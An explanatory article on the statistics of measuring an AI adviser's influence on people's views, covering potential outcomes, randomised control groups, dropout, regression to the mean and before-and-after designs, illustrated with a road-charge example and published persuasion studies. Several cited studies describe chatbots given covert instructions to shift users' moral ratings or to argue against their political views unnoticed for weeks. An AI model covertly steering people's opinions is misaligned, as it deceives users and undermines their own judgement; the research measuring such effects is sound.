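# Individual and population counterfactuals in measuring an AI adviser's influence

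## The answer a person would have given without the adviser

An AI adviser is an AI system that a person consults while forming a view or making a decision. Suppose someone consults one about a contested question, such as whether their city should charge drivers to enter the centre, and afterwards rates their support for the charge at 60 on a scale from 0 to 100. Measuring the adviser's influence on this person means working out how much the conversation affected that rating.

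Many people are in this position. ChatGPT alone had 900 million weekly users by February 2026, as Conlon and Schwardmann report in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). People ask chatbots about money, jobs, and medical and legal problems. They also ask about moral decisions, according to surveys Maier, Wong and colleagues cite in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026).

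The adviser's effect on this person's answer is the difference between the 60 they gave and the number they would have given, on the same question and at the same time, had they not consulted the adviser. If that number is also 60, the adviser made no difference to the answer. If it is 45, the adviser raised their support by 15 points. If it is 72, the adviser lowered their support by 12 points, even though they still come out in favour. Neither the 60 nor a transcript of the conversation is enough to show this effect, because an adviser may argue for the charge at length with someone who would have ended at 60 anyway, while a fact mentioned in passing may move someone else by twenty points.

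### Defining the effect

Statisticians call the two numbers potential outcomes and write them Y(1) and Y(0). Here Y(1) is the assisted answer, the one the person would reach after consulting the adviser, and Y(0) is the unassisted answer, the one the same person would reach without it. The individual effect is the difference:

individual effect = Y(1) − Y(0)

The notation comes from the study of medical treatments and social programmes, and researchers already apply it to AI advice. *Triage Score* (2026) studies judges who receive algorithmic recommendations. It uses D(1) for the decision a judge would make with the recommendation and D(0) for the decision the same judge would make without it.

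Both answers belong to one person at one moment. In *Causality*, a textbook chapter on this framework, Imbens and Rubin (2015) define the effect of an aspirin as the difference between your headache an hour after taking it and your headache at that same hour had you not taken it. How your head felt beforehand isn't part of the definition. Likewise, what our road-charge supporter thought last week is not Y(0), though it may be a decent guess at it.

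The definition also doesn't specify what happens "without the adviser". The statistician Paul Holland wrote in *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986) that the effect of a cause is always relative to some other cause. A person who doesn't ask a chatbot might search the web, ring a friend, or answer off the top of their head, and each could give a different value of Y(0). Experiments use different comparisons. Maier and colleagues compared people who discussed a donation with ChatGPT-5.5 to people who discussed it with nobody and to people who discussed it with another person. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had their comparison group chat with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic. A ten-point effect relative to a neutral chat is a different quantity from a ten-point effect relative to an hour's reading.

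There is a similar looseness on the assisted side, because a chatbot can give the same person different replies on different occasions. Imbens and Rubin discuss the parallel case of two aspirin tablets, one fresh and one stale. A researcher can treat them as separate treatments, or can define the treatment as a tablet drawn at random. The random draw is probably the more natural reading for an adviser: Y(1) is then the answer the person reaches after whatever conversation the system happens to produce. (All this takes for granted that a person has one definite unassisted answer in the first place, which is open to doubt.)

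The average effect is the mean of the individual effects across a population. A subgroup effect is their mean among people who share a measured characteristic, preferably one that the adviser cannot have altered, such as age or past habits. For instance, Conlon and Schwardmann looked separately at people who use AI tools at least weekly, and found that AI advice pulled these people's choices away from their initial leanings more strongly than it did other people's. Even in a narrow subgroup, the effect is still a mean over several people.

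### Why one answer is always missing

The person at 60 consulted the adviser, so Y(1) is 60 and Y(0) is unobserved. For a neighbour who decided without the adviser, we observe only Y(0). No one can observe both outcomes for the same person, so no one can observe the adviser's effect on that person. Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

The problem is obvious in some of Holland's examples. A fourth-grader who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme can't also spend that year on the standard one, so nobody can observe what the new programme did for that child. The problem is easy to miss in other examples, such as when someone flicks a light switch and sees the room light up. They feel sure that the room would have stayed dark without the flick, but they only assumed this. The assumption is excellent for most rooms. If the light had been going on and off by itself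 all evening, though, they would have learned very little from the flick.

The question for an AI adviser is whether people's opinions stay the same unless something changes them, or fluctuate on their own. Surveying more people doesn't remove the difficulty, because we also don't know what each additional respondent would have answered without the adviser.

### Holland's ways round the problem

Holland described two ways to draw causal inferences despite the missing outcome. The "scientific" solution, which has two forms, is to fill in that outcome by assumption. The "statistical" solution is to leave it unknown and estimate an effect for a population instead.

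One form of the scientific solution uses another person's answer in place of the missing one. If two people would answer alike without the adviser, and would also answer alike with it, then only one of them needs to consult it, and the difference between their answers is the adviser's effect on either person. Holland calls this assumption unit homogeneity. Laboratory scientists make it plausible by preparing samples until they look identical in every relevant respect, though looking identical doesn't prove that the samples would respond identically.

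Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, gave participants the same facts about two fictional patients and asked which should receive the only available kidney. In one of the harder comparisons, 53 per cent of the choices went to one patient and 47 per cent to the other, so a stranger's choice would have predicted one's own hardly better than a coin toss. In the easy comparisons, agreement was above 99 per cent. It is therefore fair to treat people as interchangeable on questions where almost everyone agrees, but an adviser's influence is not much of a worry on those questions. Matching people on what a researcher can measure helps. Conlon and Schwardmann found that, in nearly all of 30 tasks, the direction in which participants said they were leaning predicted the choices of those who got no AI chat. But two people who both lean towards a road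 charge may still settle on different levels of support, such as 55 and 80.

The other form replaces the missing answer with one the same person gives at a different time. A researcher asks them once without the adviser and once with it, then subtracts one answer from the other. Holland requires that the unassisted answer not depend on when the question is asked (temporal stability) and that the earlier round not affect the later one (causal transience). Light switches meet both conditions. Imbens and Rubin count a person at another time as a different unit, and call it a "fundamental mistake" to treat the two as the same by definition. They write that assuming time makes little difference is often reasonable for a tap, and typically less so for human beings.

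There is fairly direct evidence on how stable people's answers are over time. Boerstler and colleagues gave the same people the same kidney comparisons, without an adviser, in up to ten sessions over two weeks, shuffling the layout so that repeats were hard to spot. On the controversial comparisons, people departed from their usual choice about 10 to 18 per cent of the time. In the second study by Boerstler and colleagues, people kept to their usual choice about 99 per cent of the time when the comparison was uncontroversial. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger study of the same kind, with 404 people who completed at least three sessions, and found changes of 6 to 20 per cent depending on the comparison. People switched more often on harder comparisons. These were all choices between two options. Answers on a 0-100 scale may well change more often,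 because they can also drift by amounts too small to flip a choice.

The "no trace" condition matters most when the advice comes first and the unassisted answer afterwards, because the advice then has to wear off completely. In experiments where the AI was trying to persuade, it did not:

- Hackenburg and colleagues found that an average effect of 12.9 points on a 0-100 agreement scale had shrunk to 1.9 points when they returned to people five to ten months later. That is a large decay, but the remainder was still distinguishable from zero.
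- According to *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36 and 42 per cent of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month.
- Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 people discuss moral scenarios with a chatbot that had covert instructions to shift their ratings. Where it argued for leniency, the mean immorality rating on a nine-point scale went from 7.5 to 7.0 straight after the talk, and stood at 6.8 two weeks later among the 47 who came back.

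The study by Teng and colleagues is small. Its chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift on their own, though Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation for their results. An AI's influence also does not always last. In a separate experiment on charitable giving, Hackenburg and colleagues could no longer detect the AI's effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

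If researchers wait many months for the advice to wear off, the person's unassisted answer may change for other reasons, so the wait protects one of Holland's conditions but undermines the other. Asking for the unassisted answer first is better because it avoids any lingering effect of the advice, but this method still assumes that thinking the question through once and committing to a number doesn't change the later assisted answer.

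Holland's statistical solution doesn't try to fill in anyone's blank. It rests on a piece of arithmetic, namely that the mean of a set of differences equals the difference of the means:

average effect = mean of Y(1) − mean of Y(0)

The adviser's average effect is the mean of the differences between each person's assisted and unassisted answers, which nobody can observe. It equals the mean assisted answer minus the mean unassisted answer, and a researcher can estimate those two means from different people. The first comes from people who consulted the adviser and the second from people who did not, provided that chance decided who went into which group. This method doesn't require people to be identical or never to change their minds, but it doesn't show how much the adviser changed any particular person's answer.

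### Three worlds with the same average

The size of that loss depends on how much the individual effects vary from person to person, which statisticians call heterogeneity. Suppose six people's unassisted answers on the road charge would be 30, 40, 50, 50, 60 and 70, and they all consult the adviser in each of three hypothetical worlds. In world A, everyone's answer rises by 2 points. In world B, one person's answer rises by 12 and the others don't change. In world C, three people's answers rise by 12 and the other three fall by 8. The table gives each person's assisted answer, with the individual effect in brackets.

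| Person | Unassisted answer | World A | World B | World C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 32 (+2) | 30 (0) | 42 (+12) |
| 2 | 40 | 42 (+2) | 40 (0) | 52 (+12) |
| 3 | 50 | 52 (+2) | 50 (0) | 42 (−8) |
| 4 | 50 | 52 (+2) | 62 (+12) | 42 (−8) |
| 5 | 60 | 62 (+2) | 60 (0) | 72 (+12) |
| 6 | 70 | 72 (+2) | 70 (0) | 62 (−8) |
| Mean | 50 | 52 (+2) | 52 (+2) | 52 (+2) |

The average effect is +2 in all three worlds. Everyone in world A moved by exactly that amount, but nobody in worlds B and C did. In world C, the adviser moved everyone by at least 8 points, some up and some down, so most of the movement cancelled out in the average.

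Exactly one person in each world ends at 62. The adviser raised that person's support by 2 points in world A and by 12 in world B, and lowered it by 8 in world C. Someone who knew both the assisted answer and the correct average effect would still not know which of these had happened.

World A is what Holland calls constant effect. This is a weaker assumption than interchangeability, since the six people can disagree as long as the adviser moves them all equally, and it is the only case in which the average effect is also each person's effect. A researcher can partly test it by estimating subgroup effects, which must be equal if the effect is constant. Suppose persons 3, 4 and 6 drive to work and the others don't. In world C the subgroup effects are −8 for drivers and +12 for the rest, which rules out a constant effect. In world B they are +4 and 0, which also rules it out, although no driver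 in world B moved by 4. Holland warned that when effects vary widely and we are interested in one particular person, the average "may be irrelevant, no matter how carefully we estimate it".

In a medical example from Imbens and Rubin, having surgery instead of a drug changes the survival of four patients by +6, −1, +4 and −1 years. The mean gain is two years, but half the patients are worse off. The donation experiment by Maier and colleagues hints at such variation with a real adviser. Out of a possible £97, people gave £25.80 on average after talking to the chatbot and £30.40 with no advice, a difference too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Yet two of the people who talked to the chatbot cut the amount they had first intended to give by £96 and £73. People can change their minds without advice, so these cuts don't measure the chatbot's effect on either person, but they are a reason to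 hesitate before concluding that it affected no one.

### Why an effect is not yet a fault

Losing a year of life is clearly bad for the patients, but neither direction is clearly bad on a 0-100 scale of support for a road charge. Steering, meaning any change the adviser causes in a person's conclusion, includes cases where someone learns something true and changes their mind. Conlon and Schwardmann found that chatting with an AI narrowed the gap between people who had started out leaning in opposite directions, and that it made people more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. Many of those individual effects were presumably improvements. The size of an effect doesn't show whether it was an improvement either. Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, so a shift of 12 points could follow from a sound traffic study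 or an invented one.

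## Comparing groups of people with and without the adviser

Suppose a researcher recruits 2,000 people to find out how much an AI adviser changes support for the road charge. A computer picks 1,000 of them at random to consult the adviser, and the other 1,000 form a control group that answers without it. Everyone rates their support from 0 to 100, and the researcher subtracts the control group's mean rating from the adviser group's. If the control group's mean is 50 and the adviser group's is 52, the estimated average effect is +2. Statisticians call this estimate the difference in means.

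The control group's mean answer estimates what the adviser group's mean would have been without the adviser. No single control participant's answer shows how a particular person who consulted the adviser would have answered without it.

### Why random assignment works

Write T = 1 for people who get the adviser and T = 0 for people who don't. E stands for the average over all the ways the random assignment could have turned out, and the vertical bar means "among people with". Then:

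E[difference in means] = E[Y(1) | T = 1] − E[Y(0) | T = 0]

= E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)] = average effect

The first line restates what the researcher observes, assisted answers from one group and unassisted answers from the other. The second line drops the conditions, which random assignment permits because a random draw is unrelated to what anyone would answer with or without the adviser.

The step fails if people choose for themselves whether to consult the adviser. In the world where the adviser raises everyone's support by 2 points, suppose that three of the six people from the earlier table, whose unassisted answers are 50, 60 and 70, consult it, and the other three, at 30, 40 and 50, don't. The group means are then 62 and 40, a difference of 22 points, of which the adviser caused 2.

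A random draw could pick the same three people. There are 20 ways to choose three people out of six, and across those 20 draws the difference in means ranges from −18 to +22 and averages exactly 2. So the algebra shows only that the method is right on average over possible draws, and any single draw may be far off.

### How far off one experiment can be

The standard error measures how far the estimate typically lands from the true average effect. For two randomised groups, researchers estimate it as:

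standard error = √(s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀)

Here s₁ and s₀ are the standard deviations of the answers in the adviser and control groups, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of people. If both standard deviations are 25 and each group has 1,000 people, the standard error is about 1.1 points. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors either side of the estimate, so for an estimated effect of 2 points it runs from −0.2 to 4.2. Even with 2,000 participants, a 2-point effect is hard to distinguish from no effect. With 4,000 people in each group, the standard error would halve and the interval would be 0.9 to 3.1.

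(If the researcher only cares about the people in the experiment, this formula slightly overstates the error whenever individual effects vary. The exact version subtracts a term for that variation, which nobody can calculate, because nobody observes an individual effect.)

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports three experiments large enough to make the standard error small. UK adults rated their agreement with a political stance from 0 to 100, talked to an AI, and rated the stance again. The experiments used 707 stances and 19 AI models, all instructed to persuade. The total of 76,977 participants includes repeat participants, and there were 42,357 separate individuals. The effect is the difference in the second rating between the treatment and control groups, and the first rating makes the estimate more precise. Among people who also answered a follow-up a month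 later, talking to GPT-4o had raised agreement in the second rating by 8.8 points relative to the control group, with a standard error of 0.39 and so an interval of about 8.0 to 9.6. The average effect across all conditions was 9.4 points, and it was 15.2 among people who initially disagreed with the stance.

The smaller group contributes most of the error, so a large adviser group can't make up for a small control group. For example, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation with a persuading AI (1,528 people), a professional fundraiser (1,019) or an AI on a neutral topic (341). The persuading AI raised donations by 21.3p relative to the neutral chat (interval 16.6p to 26.0p) and by 14.7p relative to the fundraisers (interval 11.3p to 18.1p). The second interval is narrower, as one would expect with a comparison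 group three times as large.

### What the control group does instead

The control group's answers define "unassisted" for an experiment, so the definition depends on what the researcher asks that group to do. Three common-sense options are doing nothing, chatting with an AI about something else, and thinking about the question alone for the same amount of time as the assisted group. The choice changes what the estimated effect includes.

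| Control group | What the estimated effect includes |
|---|---|
| No conversation | The adviser's facts and arguments, time spent on the question, and the experience of chatting with an AI |
| AI chat on an unrelated topic | The adviser's facts and arguments, and time spent on the question |
| Equal time to think alone | The adviser's facts and arguments, and the experience of chatting with an AI |

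Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026), in *What Would Jeeves Do?*, randomly assigned about 4,000 Americans to four groups. One group learned the actual past rate of inflation, one talked to an AI assistant for up to five minutes about inflation and its implications for their spending and saving, one did both, and the control group did neither. People mostly asked the assistant about their household budgets, and it generally recommended cutting back. Gorodnichenko and Heil found that this advice changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending.

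Some of these people might have made the same cuts after five minutes alone with a bank statement. If we want to measure the effect of access to an assistant, we should include the extra thinking that access causes. But if we want to measure what the advice adds to a person's own thinking, we should exclude it, and we will tend to credit it to the adviser if we use a no-conversation control.

Comparing a chatbot with no conversation also makes a null result more informative. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared no conversation with two kinds of chatbot, an ordinary one and one instructed to argue for a side. Only the second had a detectable effect on people's political positions. The comparison for the ordinary chatbot captured the effects of time spent on the topic and the experience of the chat as well as the content, so unless these effects offset each other,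 none of them was large.

Giving the control group an unrelated chat removes some of the effects of the conversation other than those of the advice itself. In the second and third experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, the control group talked to an AI about topics such as dogs, office work or iPhones. Because both groups spent time typing to a chatbot, any boredom or goodwill this produced should largely cancel. Time spent on the political question doesn't cancel in the same way, since the control group's chat was about something else. But participants in every condition had to write out the reasons for their initial view before their conversation, so the control group had also thought about the question before the second rating.

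Giving a control group equal time to think alone probably comes closest to what people mean when they wonder what they'd have concluded by themselves. But outside an experiment, someone without an adviser may never spend ten minutes thinking about a road charge, so this control group can be more reflective than the unassisted public. The thinking time is also hard to enforce, since nobody can check what a participant was thinking about.

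A control group can also get advice from someone other than the AI adviser. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first experiment, each participant rated one of ten UK policy stances, and software then randomly paired them with a persuading AI, a human persuader or a neutral AI chat. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person. The human persuaders were 132 ordinary members of the public, 87 top performers from an earlier persuasion tournament, and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions.

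The AI's effect was about 13 points relative to the neutral chat, 8.2 relative to the ordinary people, 5.6 relative to the tournament performers and 4.6 relative to the debaters. All four figures are correct, because each compares the same AI with a different alternative.

Researchers can also compare the adviser with a modified version of it, which isolates the effect of what they modified. Hackenburg and colleagues did this in their second experiment by limiting one AI condition to roughly the speed and message length of a human debater. The unrestricted AI moved people 4.2 points further than the restricted one, which tied with debaters who had received about eight hours of extra coaching. A good part of the AI's effect therefore came from how much text it could deliver in a conversation, which lasted a median of 14 minutes.

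### Comparisons that last for weeks

Little besides the conversation can change someone's mind about a policy in 14 minutes. Over eight weeks, a council traffic study, a rise in petrol prices or a neighbour's fine could also change it. People's answers also change for no visible reason, as the repeated kidney questions showed.

Suppose support for the road charge starts at 50 in both groups and eight weeks later is 45 in the adviser group and 44 in the control group. The adviser's average effect is +1 point, even though support in the adviser group fell by 5 points. Without the control group, a researcher would get both the size and the direction of the effect wrong. With it, the researcher doesn't need to list the other causes of the fall, because events that affect both groups equally cancel out when the groups are compared.

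Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Another used an unmodified chatbot. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes/no question about the policy, these shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

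The covert effect is tiny. If the three groups were of equal size, the formula above gives a standard error of about 0.04 standard deviations before adjusting for earlier answers, which is larger than the effect. A researcher who had only compared people's views before and after could not have separated such a small shift from eight weeks of ordinary drift.

The 1-point difference measures only the effect of the covert arguing. The comparison group also had a chatbot for eight weeks, so any effect an ordinary chatbot has on people's views is present in both groups and cancels out. The result therefore doesn't estimate how much eight weeks with an AI adviser changes people's views compared with having no AI at all.

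The experiment also assigned people to a chatbot that would argue if the topic arose, so a user who never brought up economic policy may have heard no arguments. The 1-point estimate is an average that includes these users. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla reasonably treat this as a strength. They argue that survey experiments, which assign people to openly persuasive conversations, likely overstate the risk to democracies because chatbots can't force people into such conversations. The 21-point estimate measures the effect of an open conversation on people who have one. The total effect on a population depends at least as much on how many people would have one if left to themselves.

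### What can spoil the comparison

Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, and several things can undo this before the researcher collects the answers.

The most familiar problem is dropout that differs between groups. If the adviser irritates opponents of the road charge and some of them quit the study, the people left in the adviser group will be more supportive on average, and the difference in means will show an effect even if the adviser changed nobody's mind. The possible error depends on how many people leave. If 2 in every 100 leave one group, its mean can be off by at most 2 points on a 0-100 scale. That error could not account for the 9-point effects in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, but it could easily create or hide an effect of 1 point.

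Between 1.7 and 3.5 per cent of participants in those experiments dropped out after assignment, with some signs that the rate differed between conditions. The main results held when the researchers replaced each missing final answer with the person's own first answer, which assumes that the conversation had not changed their answers.

In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, 3.5 to 5.0 per cent of participants dropped out, and in the first two experiments dropout was lower in the AI and control conditions than among people assigned to human persuaders. They used a stricter check called Lee bounds, which removes people from the group with less dropout until both groups have kept the same share of their participants. One calculation removes those with the highest answers, and a second removes those with the lowest. The two results are lower and upper bounds on the effect among people who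 would have finished in either group, provided that the assignment doesn't make some people more likely to finish and others less likely. The AI's advantage over the human persuaders was above zero at both bounds. Dropout is a harder problem in long follow-ups. Only about two-thirds of the participants in the attitude experiments came back months later, although the return rate was similar for those who had talked to an AI and those who had talked to a person.

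Another threat is that control participants use AI anyway. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists this among the problems particular to studying AI. Suppose the adviser would move everyone by 10 points, and 30 per cent of the control group consult it on their own. The control mean would then rise by 3 points, and the difference in means would fall to 7 points.

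Excluding the control participants who used AI makes the comparison worse, because the remaining controls would all be people who didn't seek advice, while the adviser group would still include people who would have sought it on their own. If the researcher knows how many people in each group used the adviser, they can instead divide the difference in outcomes by the difference in use. Everyone in the adviser group used it and 30 per cent of the controls did, so the assignment changed use by 70 percentage points, and dividing the measured difference of 7 by 0.7 recovers the effect of 10. This estimate applies to people whose use depended on the assignment, and it assumes that the assignment affected their views only through that use. In a short session, it is easier to prevent controls from using AI. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting so that human persuaders couldn't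 paste in arguments from an AI.

Participants can also influence one another. Suppose a woman in the adviser group becomes 10 points more supportive of the road charge and persuades her husband, who is in the control group, to become 4 points more supportive. Their changes differ by 6 points, although the adviser caused 14 points of movement in that household. The husband's "unassisted" answer now depends on which group his wife was in, so he no longer has a single Y(0). The usual remedy, which the guidelines also recommend, is to randomise whole households, teams or school classes, so that people who influence one another are in the same group. This makes the estimate less precise, because 1,000 couples who think alike provide less information than 2,000 strangers.

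The adviser may change during a long study. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* compared the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o and found effects of 8.6 and 11.8 points. If a company replaced one with the other halfway through an experiment, the researcher would measure an average over two different treatments, which is why the guidelines advise fixing the model version in advance.

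### Which world a 1-point effect describes

Suppose none of these things went wrong in the eight-week experiment, and the covert chatbot's average effect really was 1 percentage point. The earlier table had three worlds with the same average: one where everyone moved slightly, one where a single person moved a lot, and one where people moved in opposite directions and their changes mostly cancelled out.

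On the yes/no question, a difference in means of 1 percentage point can't come from everyone moving by 1 point, because each person either changes sides or doesn't. One person in every hundred may have switched to the chatbot's side while the other 99 answered as they would have anyway. Or 11 in every hundred may have switched to its side while 10 others, who would have taken that side without the chatbot, took the opposite side because of it. Both cases give a difference of exactly 1 point.

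On a graded attitude scale, all three worlds remain possible. The chatbot might have shifted everyone by 0.034 standard deviations. If only a tenth of the users raised the topic, it might instead have shifted those users by 0.34 on average, about as much as the open conversation did, and had no effect on the rest.

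## Comparing one person's views before and after advice

A randomised experiment can show that an adviser raised support for the road charge by 2 points on average, but not whose support it raised. An obvious way to try to find out is to ask everyone to rate their support before and after consulting the adviser. If someone's rating goes from 45 to 60, the adviser seems to have raised that person's support by 15 points.

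This design is appealing because each person seems to serve as their own control. People differ in income, politics and whether they own a car, but subtracting each person's earlier answer from their later one removes these differences. Nobody has to go without the adviser, and the researcher gets a measured change for every participant.

A before-and-after comparison can have a smaller standard error than a randomised experiment, but it estimates the mean change in people's answers, not the adviser's effect, and recruiting more people won't change that. Suppose the standard deviation of people's answers is 25 and their answers on two occasions correlate at 0.8. If the adviser has no effect, the before-and-after changes have a standard deviation of about 16, so the mean change among 1,000 people has a standard error of 0.5 points, compared with 1.1 in the randomised experiment with 2,000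 people.

### What the change is made of

Call the earlier answer B. The person then consults the adviser and gives the assisted answer, Y(1). We can add and subtract the unassisted answer, Y(0):

before-and-after change = Y(1) − B

= [Y(1) − Y(0)] + [Y(0) − B]

The first bracket is the individual effect, and the second is the change that would have happened without the adviser. The observed change equals the individual effect only if the second bracket is zero, so anyone who reads the change as the adviser's effect is assuming that the person's answer would have stayed the same without the adviser.

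Suppose the person who went from 45 to 60 would have said 52 if asked again without the adviser. Then the adviser's effect was 8 points, and the other 7 would have happened anyway. In an invented breakdown, they might come from these sources:

| Source of the change | Points |
|---|---|
| The adviser's effect | +8 |
| The person's own further thinking | +5 |
| Outside events | −2 |
| Measurement noise | +6 |
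| Reaction to having been asked before | −2 |
| Before-and-after change | +15 |

The researcher sees only the bottom row.

People can change their views through further thinking, without any advice. Someone who has just given a numerical answer to a question may keep thinking about it, and remember ten minutes later how often their bus gets stuck behind cars. Outside events matter little over ten minutes but a lot over several weeks. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* treats both as threats to a study, under the names "maturation" and "history". The guidelines give the example of an eight-week coding study in which everyone improves through practice, with or without AI.

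Measurement noise is any difference between two answers that doesn't reflect a difference in opinion. People misread questions, let go of a slider too early, or can't remember whether they meant 45 as mild opposition or indifference.

Answering a question once can shift a person's second answer in either direction. Some people repeat their first number to look consistent, and others change theirs because they guess that the researcher hopes to see movement. Asking first might also alter how much the adviser influences people, which is a separate problem. Even the first answer may be affected by the treatment. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, had to tell some participants in advance that they would be talking live to another person. Before any conversation began, these participants differed from the others in their feelings towards political opponents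 and their willingness to compromise, but not in their answers on the policy itself.

### Weight of advice

Psychologists who study how people take advice from one another often use a measure with the same assumption inside it. A participant makes a numerical estimate, sees an adviser's estimate and then gives a final one. The weight of advice is the share of the distance to the adviser's number that the participant travelled:

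weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose someone estimates that the road charge would keep 4,000 cars a day out of the centre. The adviser says 6,000, and the person settles on 4,600. The weight of advice is 600/2,000, or 0.3. A value of 0 means the person kept their first estimate, and a value of 1 means they adopted the adviser's.

Using the whole revision as the numerator attributes all of it to the adviser, which assumes the person would otherwise have repeated 4,000. If they would have revised their estimate to 4,400 on their own, the adviser moved it by only 200 of the 1,600 cars between 4,400 and the advice, and the weight would be 0.125.

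Noise causes a further problem because researchers often reset weights below 0 to 0 and weights above 1 to 1. Suppose participants first estimate 4,000 and then receive advice of 6,000, which has no effect on them. After reconsidering, half go up to 5,000 and half go down to 3,000. Their weights are 0.5 and −0.5, which correctly average zero. After the reset, the average is 0.25, so the advice appears to have moved estimates a quarter of the way toward it.

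In a short experiment with the first estimate still on the screen, it may be reasonable to assume that most people would repeat it without advice. The measure also can be used only if the adviser names a number, which a chatbot arguing for a road charge usually doesn't do.

### Second answers without advice

In *Measuring the Crowd Within* (2008), Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people factual questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, and then unexpectedly asked them to guess again without any advice. Half the participants made their second guess immediately and half made it three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses tended to be closer to the truth than either guess alone, and the gain was larger after three weeks.

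Averaging can only help in this way if the errors in the two guesses partly differ, so the first guess can't have been everything the person had to say on the question. But Vul and Pashler explicitly asked for a different guess, so their study doesn't show how often people revise an answer when they are free to repeat it.

The repeated kidney questions from Boerstler and colleagues are better evidence of how often people's answers change without advice. On controversial comparisons, 10 to 18 per cent of answers departed from the person's usual choice. If each answer is independent and everyone is about equally changeable, two answers from the same person will disagree between 18 and 30 per cent of the time (2 × 0.10 × 0.90 and 2 × 0.18 × 0.82). A researcher who placed a chatbot between the two answers would record all of these disagreements as changes of mind after talking to an AI.

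### Why an answer of 80 tends to fall

Changes without advice don't simply scatter in all directions from wherever a person started. Take a population whose answers on the road charge have a mean of 50, a standard deviation of 25 and a correlation of 0.8 between two occasions. Nobody gets any advice in between, and opinion as a whole doesn't shift. The expected second answer is:

expected second answer = 50 + 0.8 × (first answer − 50)

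This gives 74 for people who first answer 80 and 26 for people who first answer 20. Statisticians call this shift toward the average regression to the mean. It happens because the people who say 80 today include some who usually say about 70 and some who usually say about 90. More people hold views near 70 than near 90, so an 80 is more often unusually high for the person giving it than unusually low.

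If an adviser argued against the charge to people who had answered 80, their answers would fall 6 points towards its position even if they had ignored its advice. If it argued for the charge, the same fall would make the advice appear to have backfired. Teng and colleagues had to rule out this drift when their chatbot pushed extreme moral ratings towards the middle.

Regression to the mean also affects weight of advice. Suppose the adviser recommends 50 to someone who starts at 80. Without advice, their expected second answer is 74, so the expected weight of advice is (74 − 80)/(50 − 80) = 0.2 even when the adviser has no effect. It is the same for any other starting answer except 50, because it equals one minus the correlation between first and second answers.

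Regression to the mean doesn't change the average of the whole population, because the people above 50 fall by as much as the people below 50 rise. If everyone takes part and the adviser argues the same side to all of them, regression adds nothing to the mean before-and-after change. It can distort the result when researchers select people by their first answer, or when the adviser chooses its side based on that answer. An adviser that always argued against a person's initial view would appear to move this population about 4 points towards its side, even if it had no effect on anyone.

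### Counting the people who changed their minds

Researchers often report how many people changed their answers instead of the average change. Noels, Rogiers and colleagues give an example in *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey of studies published up to October 2025. In a study of the 2024 US presidential election, nearly 20 per cent of Trump supporters reduced their support after talking to a chatbot. That figure includes anyone who would have given a lower answer the second time without the chatbot, so it isn't a count of the people the chatbot persuaded. People who start at the top of a scale can only give the same answer or a lower one the second time.

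We can calculate how large such a count would be if the adviser had no effect. In the population above, changes between two answers have a standard deviation of 25 × √(2 × (1 − 0.8)), or about 15.8 points, so a 10-point move is 0.63 standard deviations. If we treat the changes as bell-shaped and ignore the ends of the scale, about 26 per cent of people will move 10 points or more towards the side the adviser argued for, and another 26 per cent will move at least that far the other way. If the adviser argues against each person's first view, the share moving 10 points or more towards the adviser's side rises to about 35 per cent, still with no effect from the adviser.

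Medicine has a long-running dispute about the same kind of count. Trials often classify patients as "responders" if their symptoms improve by more than some threshold. The statistician Stephen Senn criticised this practice in *Statistical Pitfalls of Personalized Medicine* (2018) and elsewhere. A patient who improves once after taking a drug might have improved without it, and might not improve the next time. The threshold can also put two patients in different categories when their improvements differ only slightly.

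Subtracting the count in a control group doesn't solve this. For example, we can scale up the three worlds from the earlier table, each with an average effect of +2, to a large population with the random changes just described. The adviser argues for the charge in all three worlds.

| World | People who move 10 points or more towards the adviser's side | Of these, people whom the adviser raised by 10 points or more |
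|---|---|---|
| No effect | 26% | none |
| A: everyone +2 | 31% | none |
| B: one person in six +12, the rest 0 | 31% | 29% |
| C: half +12, half −8 | 34% | 81% |

Worlds A and B each have 5 more "responders" per 100 people than they would if the adviser had no effect, but in neither world did the adviser strongly move exactly 5 people per 100. In world A, it moved nobody by more than 2 points, but that was enough to push some people over a threshold they had nearly reached on their own. In world B, it moved about 17 people per 100 by 12 points, but nearly half of them are not counted as responders because their answers would otherwise have drifted down.

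### Before-and-after changes in studies of AI

Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, showed 304 people a series of factual claims and opinions. Participants rated each one on a slider from 0 to 100, read an AI response, and rated it again with their first rating still marked on the scale. The responses varied in detail and in how confident they sounded. Participants always saw an AI response before rating again, so the study has no second ratings made without one.

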